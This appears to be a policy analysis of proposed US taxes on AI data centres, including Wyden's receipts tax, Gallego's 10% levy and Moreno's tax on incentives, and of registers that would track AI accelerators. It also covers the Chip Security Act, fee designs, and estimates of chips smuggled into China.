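The operator owes the tax, and the white paper describes the operator as the party that runs and maintains the facility and can sell its services. This description fits a cloud company in its own building, but co-location divides those roles between a landlord, who maintains the building, and tenants, who sell the computing. Suppose the landlord collects $200 million in rent and the tenants earn $1 billion from their servers. At 3%, the tax is $6 million if the landlord is the operator and $30 million if the tenants are.

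A company that runs its own chatbot in its own data centre never sends itself an invoice. Another may sell computing to a firm it partly owns, at a price that may not be a market price. The white paper's answer is a deemed minimum, an amount of receipts that the law assumes a data centre has earned, based on its costs. In symbols:

Deemed minimum = (p × A + X) × (1 + m)

A is the cost of the buildings and equipment, and p is the share of that cost counted each year. X is the year's running expenses, such as rent, wages and electricity, and m is a profit markup based on returns in the technology industry. The operator pays tax on the deemed minimum or its actual receipts, whichever is greater. Tax authorities use a similar cost-plus method to check prices between related companies.

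The white paper sets no values for p and m, so the figures below are assumptions.

| Item for the invented data centre | Amount |
|---|---|
| One-fifth of $3 billion of hardware | $600 million |
| One-twentieth of a $700 million building and its cooling | $35 million |
| 911 million kWh of electricity at 7 cents | $64 million |
| Wages and upkeep | $50 million |
| Markup of 20% | $150 million |
| Deemed minimum receipts | $899 million |
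| Tax at 3% | $27 million |

If the owner used all the computing itself, it would owe $27 million instead of nothing. It would owe the same if it sold half for $500 million and used the rest. The share of hardware cost counted each year matters more than the markup. Raising that share from a fifth to a third would raise the deemed minimum to about $1.4 billion, well above what the data centre would earn by selling all its computing.

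Hardware makes up four-fifths of the costs in this calculation, so for a company that pays on the deemed minimum, the receipts tax is mostly a hardware levy, at about 0.7% of the purchase price a year. The tax office therefore still needs the asset ledger. By comparison, Alberta's top rate on new servers is 0.9%.

### Who falls under the deemed minimum

The white paper suggested two thresholds. The first applies to operators whose data centre assets originally cost more than $25 billion, and covers every data centre they own, lease or operate. Seven data centres like the invented one would exceed it, counting the cost of their buildings. The second applies to customers that spend at least $2 billion a year on data centre services, and covers any data centre where such a customer uses more than half the services. An independent company that owned only the invented data centre would fall below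 the $25 billion threshold, but the deemed minimum would still apply if it rented most of its racks to an AI company that met the $2 billion threshold.

That customer could try to stay below half at each site by spreading its contracts over several landlords. Financing and guarantees that amount to control also count, which the Tax Foundation thinks could bring in a very wide range of companies. A bank with $3 billion of servers for its own use is too big for the exemption for small IT departments, but it still appears to owe nothing, because it has no receipts and falls below both thresholds.

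The test compares the two amounts every year, so a new data centre can pay on the deemed minimum while it is half empty and on actual receipts once it fills up. The staff said they might allow these operators a limited credit.

### Older equipment

The white paper would reduce the tax for all but the largest companies by the share of a data centre's assets that entered service before 2024. In its example, a data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 pays 20% less. The calculation uses original cost, so a 2023 server counts in full even when it is almost worthless, and an operator can lower its tax by leaving the server in the rack.

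An operator might also pay less by moving in old machines. If the operator of the invented data centre brought in its own servers, bought for $750 million in 2023, they would make up 20% of the equipment and save it $6 million a year at a 3% rate. The law could prevent this by limiting the relief to sites that were open before 2024.

### From white paper to discussion draft

Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes the draft's rate as still "to be determined", but higher for data centres that hyperscalers use. The earlier white paper mentioned only one low rate.

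Both versions would also take existing federal tax breaks away from data centres, and here the draft differs more.

| Tax break | White paper | Discussion draft |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus depreciation | Ends for new data centres | Ends |
| Opportunity Zones, which reduce tax on investment in poorer areas | Ends for new data centres | Ends |
| Real estate investment trusts (REITs) | Ends for rent from any new data centre | Ends only for private trusts that acquire sites of at least 25 megawatts |
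| Research credit | Not named | Ends |

A REIT is a property company that can deduct the dividends it pays, so its investors pay most of the tax. Under the draft, a REIT would keep this treatment for its data centres if at least 80% of its stock traded on a public exchange. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* questions taxing identical buildings differently depending on whether their owner is listed. REITs generally own the building and its cooling, not the accelerators, so restricting the tax treatment would hardly affect the cost of AI hardware.

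Bonus depreciation affects that cost much more. It lets a company deduct the full price of its servers in the first year, instead of over the usual six tax years. For the invented data centre, the deduction on $3 billion is worth $630 million at the 21% federal tax rate. Spreading it over six years would cost a profitable owner about $78 million at 8% interest, as much as two and a half years of the receipts tax at 3%.

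### Gallego's 10% and Moreno's tax on subsidies

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, has proposed a 10% tax on data centres' gross revenue. The invented data centre, with revenue of $1 billion a year, would owe $100 million. If its costs were $850 million, as Epoch AI estimates, the tax would take two-thirds of the $150 million left after costs. At the higher cost estimate of $1.08 billion, it would owe the same tax despite already losing $80 million a year.

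Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, makes the same objection to Wyden's lower rate. He uses a Tax Foundation model of a $1 billion data centre with $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin, or $33 million in profit. Existing federal, state and local taxes take 24% to 80% of that profit, depending on location. A 3% receipts tax adds $6.6 million, or 20 percentage points, which brings the total to 100% in Santa Clara County, California. A receipts tax takes a share of profit equal to its rate divided by the profit margin, so at a 10% margin the same tax would take 30%.

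Michel's arithmetic is right if the operator can neither raise its prices nor deduct the tax. Companies can normally deduct excise taxes from taxable income, which would reduce the $6.6 million to about $5.2 million. Because AI computing is in short supply, customers would probably pay some of the rest through higher prices. But a new operator with thin margins and fixed-price contracts may well be in the position he describes.

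Ohio Republican Senator Bernie Moreno's RECLAIM Act would tax large AI data centres at 100% of the state and local incentives they receive, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

| Proposal | Base on the invented data centre | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Salinas, 1 cent per kWh | 700.8 million kWh | $7 million a year |
| Wyden, at an assumed 3% | $1 billion of receipts | $30 million a year |
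| Gallego, 10% | $1 billion of receipts | $100 million a year |
| Moreno, 100% of incentives | Exemption from a 6% sales tax on servers | $180 million once |

Under Moreno's bill, an exemption from state sales tax would be worth nothing to a data centre, because the federal government would take the same amount. States would then have no reason to keep offering exemptions. If they stopped, they would collect the sales tax themselves and the federal tax would raise little. A state could try to preserve its exemption by extending it to all business machinery and arguing that data centres no longer received an incentive. Incentives such as free land or a new road would also cause disputes, because someone would have to value them.

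### The economic objection

Computing is mostly an input that businesses use to make something else. The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces, bases his argument on Diamond and Mirrlees's result against taxing such inputs. A drug company, a weather service and a bank's fraud team all pay more when computing costs more, and how much more depends on how much computing they buy. If computing makes up 5% of a firm's costs, a 3% tax that suppliers pass on in full raises the firm's total costs by 0.15%.

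Albrecht also cites the Chamley–Judd result, which holds that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. His reason is that investors can put their money elsewhere, so workers end up bearing the tax through lower wages. That result is weaker than he suggests, because the economists Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that the best long-run tax can be positive even in the models it is based on. The Diamond–Mirrlees result also has limits, since it assumes that the government can tax all final goods as it likes and fully tax away pure profits, which no government does.

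In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, the technology policy think tank ITIF argues that a tax would slow the technology most likely to raise US labour productivity growth. The Congressional Budget Office expects that growth to average 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, whereas it often exceeded 3% in the 1960s. ITIF also rejects the claim that automation is eroding the tax base. By its calculation, labour's share of national income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell, and the historical decline has been about 0.1% a year. This is evidence that the erosion has not already happened, but it is less reassuring about the future, because the past 73 years contain nothing like the automation that supporters of a tax are worried about.

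Some supporters want to reduce the use of computing in order to slow automation. The economist Simon Johnson called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever" for this purpose. Others want to charge for harm such as noise or higher electricity prices. Albrecht accepts the principle that a tax should equal the harm an activity does to others, but argues that computing may also benefit others, which would call for a subsidy. He doubts that anyone can measure the harms or the benefits well enough to set a rate.

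Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers argue over which tax to choose before deciding what it is for. The design of Virginia's tax at least shows its purpose, which is to balance a budget. A tax meant to limit strain on the grid would charge more at times of peak demand, and would not become cheaper per kWh as data centres used more electricity, as Virginia's does above $600 million.

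Korinek and Lockwood would tax the use of AI only if business customers were exempt. Albrecht replies that this would be an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services and should not be called a compute tax. Wyden's tax does not meet Korinek and Lockwood's condition because it also applies to a data centre's sales to businesses. If a tenth of the hypothetical data centre's receipts came from consumers, a 3% tax that exempted business customers would raise $3 million instead of $30 million.

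The revenue is modest even without that exemption. The hypothetical data centre would pay $30 million a year, so raising $100 billion a year would take more than 3,300 like it. Albrecht quotes Korinek himself as expecting a compute tax to raise only "a little bit of money". The Tax Foundation estimates that a narrower bill from Senator Mark Warner, which would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. The federal deficit was $2.0 trillion in fiscal 2026 alone.

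Many economists would rather change how the United States taxes capital in general. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argues that a company with 1,000 workers already pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines, largely because of payroll taxes. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, wants depreciation rules that treat machines and workers roughly alike. The libertarian Cato Institute regards an immediate deduction for equipment as neutral because wages are also deductible immediately. For a $3 billion server order, the choice of depreciation rules matters more than the choice between 1 and 1.1 cents per kWh.

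### Whether data centres would move abroad

Wyden's tax applies to data centres in the United States, whoever their customers are. A company that served Americans from Canada would owe nothing. The white paper left foreign data centres for further consideration, but data centres in space would owe the tax on services to US customers. If the owner of one claimed to be outside US jurisdiction, its American customers would have to withhold the tax from their payments. The same rule could apply to a data centre in Canada. But a company that used its own Canadian servers would have no payment to withhold from, so the law would need a deemed minimum for foreign sites too, and auditors who could examine their costs.

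Albrecht expects a US tax to push the training of AI models to Canada or the Gulf states, and ITIF names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as alternatives. A 3% tax would add about 3.5% to the hypothetical data centre's yearly costs of $850 million. Avoiding it would save as much as cutting the price of electricity by 3.3 cents per kWh. Over five years the tax would come to $150 million, or 55 days of the data centre's revenue, so a company that had to wait two months longer for a foreign site would gain little by leaving. Gallego's 10% tax would raise costs by nearly 12%, making a move much more attractive. Canada would not always be cheaper, since Alberta's levy could cost the same site $27 million a year.

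Virginia offers some weak evidence. In March 2026, while the industry was warning that repealing the sales tax exemption would halt investment, AP reported that Amazon had just bought land for another data centre in northern Virginia. This was only one purchase, made before any tax passed. But a company can move to another US state far more easily than to another country, so a state tax ought to drive away investment sooner than a federal one.

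Companies also have non-tax reasons to look abroad. A company owned by the investment firm Blackstone gave up its part of a 2,100-acre project in Virginia after organised local opposition and a defect in the rezoning, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026). Akin reports that in November's elections, voters favoured limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local measures decided by mid-month. A tax that paid for local services might even make some sites easier to build. US controls on chip exports and on remote access to chips discourage moving abroad, because they restrict what companies can build and rent out there.

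President Trump proposed a counter-measure on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He said that US technology companies that build AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", but he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. He would probably need Congress to pass the tax, because a tariff would not apply to accelerators shipped directly from Taiwan to Brazil, and export control law forbids licence fees. The tax also might not cover American companies that rent computing from foreign owners.

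## Registering individual chips and their owners

After the first sale, nobody has to record who owns an accelerator, so a government that wants to charge owners or track the hardware cannot easily find out who has it. A chip register would fill this gap. European producer registers list only firms and the weight of equipment they sell, so they need no new entry when a server is resold. The United States has no chip register, but a bill close to passing in Congress would let the Commerce Department keep a record of exported AI chips. Most proposals describe in detail what owners should report but hardly mention who would pay for the register.

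### From first entry to scrapping

The chip maker creates the first entry by sending the register each chip's identifier and model. Accelerators already have serial numbers, but anyone can replace the label that shows them. A stronger identifier is a secret key built into the chip. The register sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the register checks the signature without learning the key. The key has to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, because someone could move a separate security chip to another machine.

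The maker also names the first buyer. That company opens an account, proves its identity and declares who ultimately controls it, which makes it harder to buy through a shell company. It does this once, and later purchases go into the same account.

When a chip is resold, the seller reports the transfer and the buyer confirms it. Without this confirmation, the seller could name a buyer who never received the chip. A proposal for an international non-profit register suggests a seven-day limit for these reports. Resellers would have to use the serial numbers on packing lists, since they cannot install every boxed accelerator to obtain its signature.

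Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour, so a record of owners does not show who uses them. The international proposal would have cloud companies report rentals as well. A customer could, for example, authorise its cloud company to record each rental on the customer's account in the register. Cloud companies might be allowed to report less detail for low-risk customers.

A chip's entry ends when its owner reports it destroyed, lost or stolen. The register's operator needs to require evidence, such as a recycler's certificate listing serial numbers, or falsely reporting chips as scrapped would become the easiest way to evade the scheme.

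Inspectors can check a large site without examining every machine. Suppose a data centre operator has secretly sold 3,000 of its 60,000 accelerators but still lists them as its own. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines, the chance that none of them is missing is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of discovering that machines are gone. To find machines that the operator never registered, the inspector picks accelerators in the racks and looks up their serial numbers. Neither check would reveal a second, undeclared building.

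Penalties could range from a warning letter for a small owner who forgot a form to criminal charges for a company that hid thousands of chips. Chipmakers could also stop selling to owners with poor compliance records, which may deter a cloud company that needs new chips every year more than a fine would.

### What the proposals leave open

In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis evaluated the idea of a chip register run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Makers would register high-end chips at manufacture, and owners would report transfers. BIS could enforce registration at manufacture through two or three companies, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market. That share excludes chips that cloud companies design and keep for themselves, which a register that starts with a sale would miss.

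Transfers abroad are harder to cover. Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for enforcing the reporting of transfers between two foreign organisations. The government would have to expand the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with US technology, and threaten to cut off firms that refused to report. Allies would probably object to that much US surveillance. BIS was also severely underfunded, and the president cannot normally give it more money without Congress.

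In its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, proposed a narrower register of large US computing clusters and the individual GPUs in them. Chip makers would report large purchases and the buyers' identities, companies with large clusters would report significant resales, and data centres would report the type and number of their chips. The proposal built on a reporting rule that BIS had proposed under an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

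The Future of Life Institute's threshold was 10^20 operations per second. At Nvidia's ratings for the GB200, a cluster reaches it with about 40,000 accelerators if the rule counts 16-bit operations, or 20,000 if it counts 8-bit ones. The hypothetical data centre would have to register either way, but an owner with 15,000 accelerators, worth about $750 million, would not. The institute suggested that 10^19 might be better, which would require that owner to register too.

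| Design | Chips covered | Who reports a resale | Who pays for the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Analysis | High-end chips, from manufacture | Owners, abroad only if the law is widened | Congress, through a larger BIS budget |
| Future of Life Institute | Chips in large US clusters | US companies that sell from such clusters | Not specified |
| International non-profit | Chips useful for training high-risk models | Seller and buyer | Not specified, apart from a refundable deposit |
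| Chip Security Act | Exported AI chips | Licence holders, if the Commerce Department asks | No fee in the published bills |

A government-funded register depends on each year's budget, and the agency with the least money may have to cut inspections first. If owners pay instead, the size and timing of the fee affect whether they register.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, a bill Tom Cotton introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The bill would also let the department keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user, and make licence holders supply that information.

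Later versions would burden industry less. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from August 2025, extends the deadline to a year and limits the duty to chips marketed for AI data centres. It accepts on-site audits or certificates from US companies in place of electronic tracking, and does not require a switch that disables the chip. The drafters had clearly not settled how the record would work, because they left a question in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

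In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version lets companies use existing business practices as security mechanisms, and lets the Commerce Department waive some rules if they would harm US competitiveness. Rehman, a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that this version calls only for "periodic" audits, so an operator that knows the date can move undeclared machines out of the building beforehand. Rehman would also make the record of locations and end-users mandatory, since it is still optional.

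On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the yearly defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. It was not yet law on 4 December, and congressional leaders had not published the final text.

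Even if the department uses its power to keep a record, the record would not include chips that stay in the United States. It would list the invented data centre's 60,000 accelerators if the centre were in Malaysia, but not if it were in Texas. A government therefore could not use this record to collect a domestic levy.

### Reports that BIS already requires

BIS can require some reporting without a new statute by attaching conditions to a licence. It did this in November 2025, when it approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

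Export licensing records show what an exporter may ship, not where the chips are, so they are a poor substitute for a register. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to licensing records published in November, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. None of those chips had shipped by then.

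Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for recipients that have US headquarters. The exemption comes with a reporting requirement, but law firms disagree about who must report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it is the exporter or whoever later transfers the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipient must report every month. BIS would have fewer firms to supervise under the first reading, but under the second it would get the information from the party that has the chips.

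The rule also covers remote access to computing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. That is about 300 GB200 accelerators, or 0.5% of the invented data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need authorisation for chips it has already installed if it starts renting them to such a customer. BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, so suppliers now have to collect some of the rental information that a register would hold.

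Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres in the country will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Checking where a chip is

One method in the Chip Security Act measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. The test depends on the chip signing its reply with a secret key, because otherwise another machine in Singapore could answer for a missing chip.

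The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff privately told him it was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

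Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects data from each server and can show BIS inspectors where the hardware is. It covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Two data centres like the one in the worked example would hold more than that. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not said what happens to a customer that refuses.

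Some cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly must enrol in Nvidia's tracking system to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to new chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). A government register has no reward as valuable to offer owners. But Nvidia's system is private, and a tax office would have no right to its data unless a law provided for it.

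### Drones: one number for each owner

In 2015, when cheap drones were selling quickly and pilots were reporting near misses, the United States had to choose between registering drones and registering their owners. That October, the Department of Transportation asked the public whether registration should happen at the point of sale or before the first flight. It also asked who would submit the data for point-of-sale registration and what this would cost sellers.

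A task force that included Walmart, Best Buy, the drone maker DJI and model aircraft clubs reported a month later. It recommended that owners register themselves before flying and put one number on all their drones. It wanted registration to be easy enough that hobbyists would do it. An enthusiast may own a dozen aircraft, some home-built and without a serial number. Registering drones at the point of sale would also miss second-hand sales, and the person who buys a drone as a gift is not the one who will fly it.

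The task force wanted drone registration to be free. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) charged $5 for a three-year registration because aviation law required it to recover the cost, but it refunded the fee to the nearly 300,000 hobbyists who registered in the first 30 days. Commercial operators pay $5 for each drone, so the FAA runs a register of owners for hobbyists and a register of individual machines for businesses.

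John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued the FAA over its rule requiring model aircraft owners to register and pay $5. In May 2017 a federal appeals court held in *Taylor v. Huerta* that the rule violated a 2012 law barring the FAA from making any new rule on model aircraft. The FAA offered refunds and let hobbyists delete their entries. Congress restored the requirement that December in the yearly defence bill, the same kind of bill that now includes the Chip Security Act. The court objected to the FAA's lack of authority, not to the fee, so a chip register that relied on a loosely worded export statute could fail in the same way.

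Nobody knows what share of owners complied. Shops never had to report sales, so the FAA cannot compare registrations with the number of drones sold. Almost a million hobbyists had registered by the end of 2019, but only about 390,000 registrations were current in late 2024, after the first ones had begun to expire. Some owners had surely stopped flying, and others had switched to drones light enough to be exempt. Hobbyists have to register only drones of more than 250 grams, and DJI began selling a 249-gram model in 2019.

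If chip makers reported their output, a chip register could compare the number of chips shipped with the number registered. If makers had shipped three million accelerators and owners had registered 2.4 million, the register's operator would know that 600,000 were missing and which company had first bought each one. Reporting would add little burden for two or three chip makers that already record serial numbers, whereas the burden on retailers is a strong argument against requiring it for drones.

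### A recovery charge

A recovery charge for the register has to allow for accelerators that nobody registers:

Fee = C / (N × (1 − u))

C is the yearly cost, N is the number of accelerators shipped and u is the share that nobody registers.

N can be estimated from Nvidia's sales. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in about four quarters. Nvidia was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so this is about 3 million accelerators of the kind in the worked example. Shipments have grown since. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion. If all of it came from systems sold at $50,000 per accelerator, Nvidia sold about 2.3 million accelerators that quarter, or about 9 million a year. This estimate is rough because the revenue includes other products.

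Two existing systems suggest a range for C. In 2019, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority expected its drone register to cost about £2.8 million ($3.6 million) a year for computer systems, identity checks and a helpdesk. Divided among an expected 170,000 owners, this came to £16.50 each, though the authority later set the fee at £9. At the high end, the International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million ($170 million) a year on accounting for nuclear material and inspecting more than 1,300 sites.

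| Yearly budget | Accelerators shipped | Fee if all are registered | Fee if a fifth are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.6 million | 3 million | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| $3.6 million | 9 million | $0.40 | $0.50 |
| $170 million | 3 million | $57 | $71 |
| $170 million | 9 million | $19 | $24 |

If a fifth of accelerators go unregistered, the fee for each of the others rises by a quarter, because they must cover the same total. The hypothetical data centre would owe $72,000 at $1.20 per accelerator, or $3.4 million at $57, which is still only 0.11% of what its hardware cost.

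The upper budget is probably too high for a register of chips alone. Most accelerators are in large buildings that inspectors can reach on ordinary flights, and electronic checks can replace some visits. But $3.6 million would pay for almost no inspections. California's tax department spends $6.7 million a year administering a recycling fee that doesn't require tracking individual products.

### First sale, transfer or yearly fee

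The timing of the fee affects whether owners keep the register up to date more than the amount does. The comparison below assumes a $170 million budget, 3 million new accelerators a year that each last five years, and one resale for every five accelerators.

| Fee due at | Chargeable events a year | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 3 million sales | $57 |
| Each resale | 600,000 resales | $283 |
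| Each year of ownership | 15 million accelerators in use | $11 |

A fee charged at first sale is paid by a few chipmakers, who can add it to the price. Buyers cannot avoid it by failing to register the chip later. It neither encourages nor discourages reports of resales. In the United States, the government would need to collect it separately from export licences, because export law forbids fees on licence applications. Revenue would also fall sharply if chip sales slumped, while 15 million register entries would still need to be maintained.

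Charging a fee for each transfer discourages owners from reporting sales to the register. Suppose a small firm sells one used accelerator and has a 5% chance of being caught if it doesn't report the sale. Reporting takes half an hour of paperwork, which costs the firm $25. Without a fee, a $500 penalty is enough to make reporting worthwhile. With a $283 fee, the penalty has to exceed $6,100. If half the sellers then don't report, the rest must pay $567 each to raise the same money. Owners could also lawfully avoid the fee by selling the company that holds the chips, or by leasing the chips out for the rest of their useful life.

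Since 1934, the US federal government has registered each machine gun and charged $200 for most transfers. In 1934, that was about the price of a new submachine gun. Congress wanted to discourage the trade in these weapons, whereas a chip register would aim to record every sale rather than discourage sales.

A yearly fee gives the seller a reason to report a sale, because the register would otherwise keep billing it for a machine it no longer has. The buyer would rather the sale went unreported. If the seller stays liable until the buyer confirms the transfer, the seller will make confirmation a condition of the sale. The register would have to send many small bills, and owners of old hardware would have a reason to report it scrapped while it was still running. An $11 fee is too low to make that lie worthwhile for most of them, but for the invented data centre it comes to $680,000 a year.

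The international proposal would use a refundable deposit, for example 5% of the chip's price. The maker pays it, and whoever owns the chip gets it back in five yearly instalments. Only the registered owner can collect an instalment, so buyers have a reason to register. Unclaimed instalments also show which chips have gone missing. On the $3 billion of hardware in the worked example, the deposit is $150 million, or $2,500 per accelerator, and the operator gets $30 million back each year.

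The proposal does not say how the register would cover its own costs, but interest on the deposits could do it. With 3 million accelerators a year, the register would hold about $22 billion, which would earn $900 million a year at 4%, five times the larger budget. Owners would bear the cost of having their money held. At 8% interest, the operator in the example would lose about $30 million by waiting for its refunds, nine times what it would pay under a $57 fee at first sale. New companies with little capital would be hit hardest. The register would also profit if it kept unclaimed deposits, so the law should send that money elsewhere.

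Rewards for informants can also make concealment risky. A bill that has passed the US Senate would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Fines would also finance the reward fund, so honest owners would not need to pay a fee.

### Objections from owners

Cloud companies treat the number of chips they own as confidential. From a full record of purchases, rivals could learn when a company was about to expand, and thieves could learn when a valuable shipment was on its way. The international proposal would nevertheless make the register public by default, to build trust and let outsiders check it. A government could instead publish only national totals, delayed by a few months, since neither fee collection nor inspection requires rivals to see the entries. Researchers already estimate the capacity of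 large data centres from permits and satellite images, so owners of these sites would lose less secrecy than owners of smaller ones. Unpublished entries could still leak, and the risk grows with every agency that has access.

Registration is more work per chip for a small owner than for a large one. A cloud company can send a file with 60,000 serial numbers, while a university laboratory has to learn the rules to register eight accelerators. Many high-end graphics cards go to gamers and film studios. A register can stop tracking a chip once it reaches a low-risk owner, keeping only the shop's order number, and require any large operator that later buys the chip to register it again. This spares individuals almost all the paperwork, but it also lets a group of buyers collect untracked chips in small lots, so someone has to audit shops that report unusually many low-risk sales.

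Repairs would make the register inaccurate if it treated every swap as a sale. If 5% of its accelerators failed each year, the hypothetical data centre would replace 3,000, or about eight a day. The maker usually takes the faulty part back and records both serial numbers, so it could report the exchange without incurring a transfer fee. Repairs by independent firms are harder to record because these firms may move a working processor to another circuit board. The processor would remain traceable after such a move if its identifier were in the processor rather than printed on the board.

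A buyer of used hardware might also discover that an earlier owner never registered it. If the registrar refused the entry or demanded years of unpaid fees, the buyer would have a strong incentive not to register it either. A free search by serial number before the purchase would protect careful buyers, and the registrar could pursue the last recorded owner for the missing report.

Millions of accelerators were sold before any register existed. By Huang's count, Nvidia sold about 4 million GPUs of the older Hopper generation alone. Fleet Intelligence works on Hopper chips, but it can't confirm cryptographically that they are genuine, as it can for the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). To register the older chips, officials would have to start from makers' sales records and ask each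 first buyer where the machines went.

Charging for these late entries would be a mistake. At $1.20 each, 4 million entries would bring in less than $5 million, and the fee would give owners who are already the hardest to find another reason not to register. The published versions of the Chip Security Act avoid part of the problem by applying when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so an old accelerator would come under the rules at its next reported sale. A chip that stays with its present owner would never come under them, though it becomes less useful for training advanced models each year.

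## What chip smuggling shows about evasion

No levy on AI hardware has run long enough for anyone to measure its leakage. The US chip tariff began in January 2026, and Alberta's operators don't have to file their first returns until 2028. The best evidence on how people hide accelerators comes from US export controls, which have required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But smugglers have a different motive from tax evaders. A buyer who faces a levy can get the chips legally by paying it, while a Chinese buyer without a licence cannot legally get the banned chips at any price.

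### How many accelerators reached China

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They wrote their report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. There is no official count, so they modelled two smuggling routes from details in news reports and combined the results.

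Part of the model multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reuses this step, with inputs of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. Intermediate values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips give 120,000 chips a year. The upper limit for sales per seller is almost 60 times the lower one, which explains much of why the final range is so wide.

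As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned chips or servers. Some sellers stated their stock, and their figures implied a total of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s in December 2024. Some listings were probably fake, and smugglers are unlikely to advertise their biggest deals.

Epoch AI later estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The unit measures computing power, so one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as more than two. Epoch AI averaged two calculations. One adds up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered schemes. The other estimates sales by dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal.

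| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

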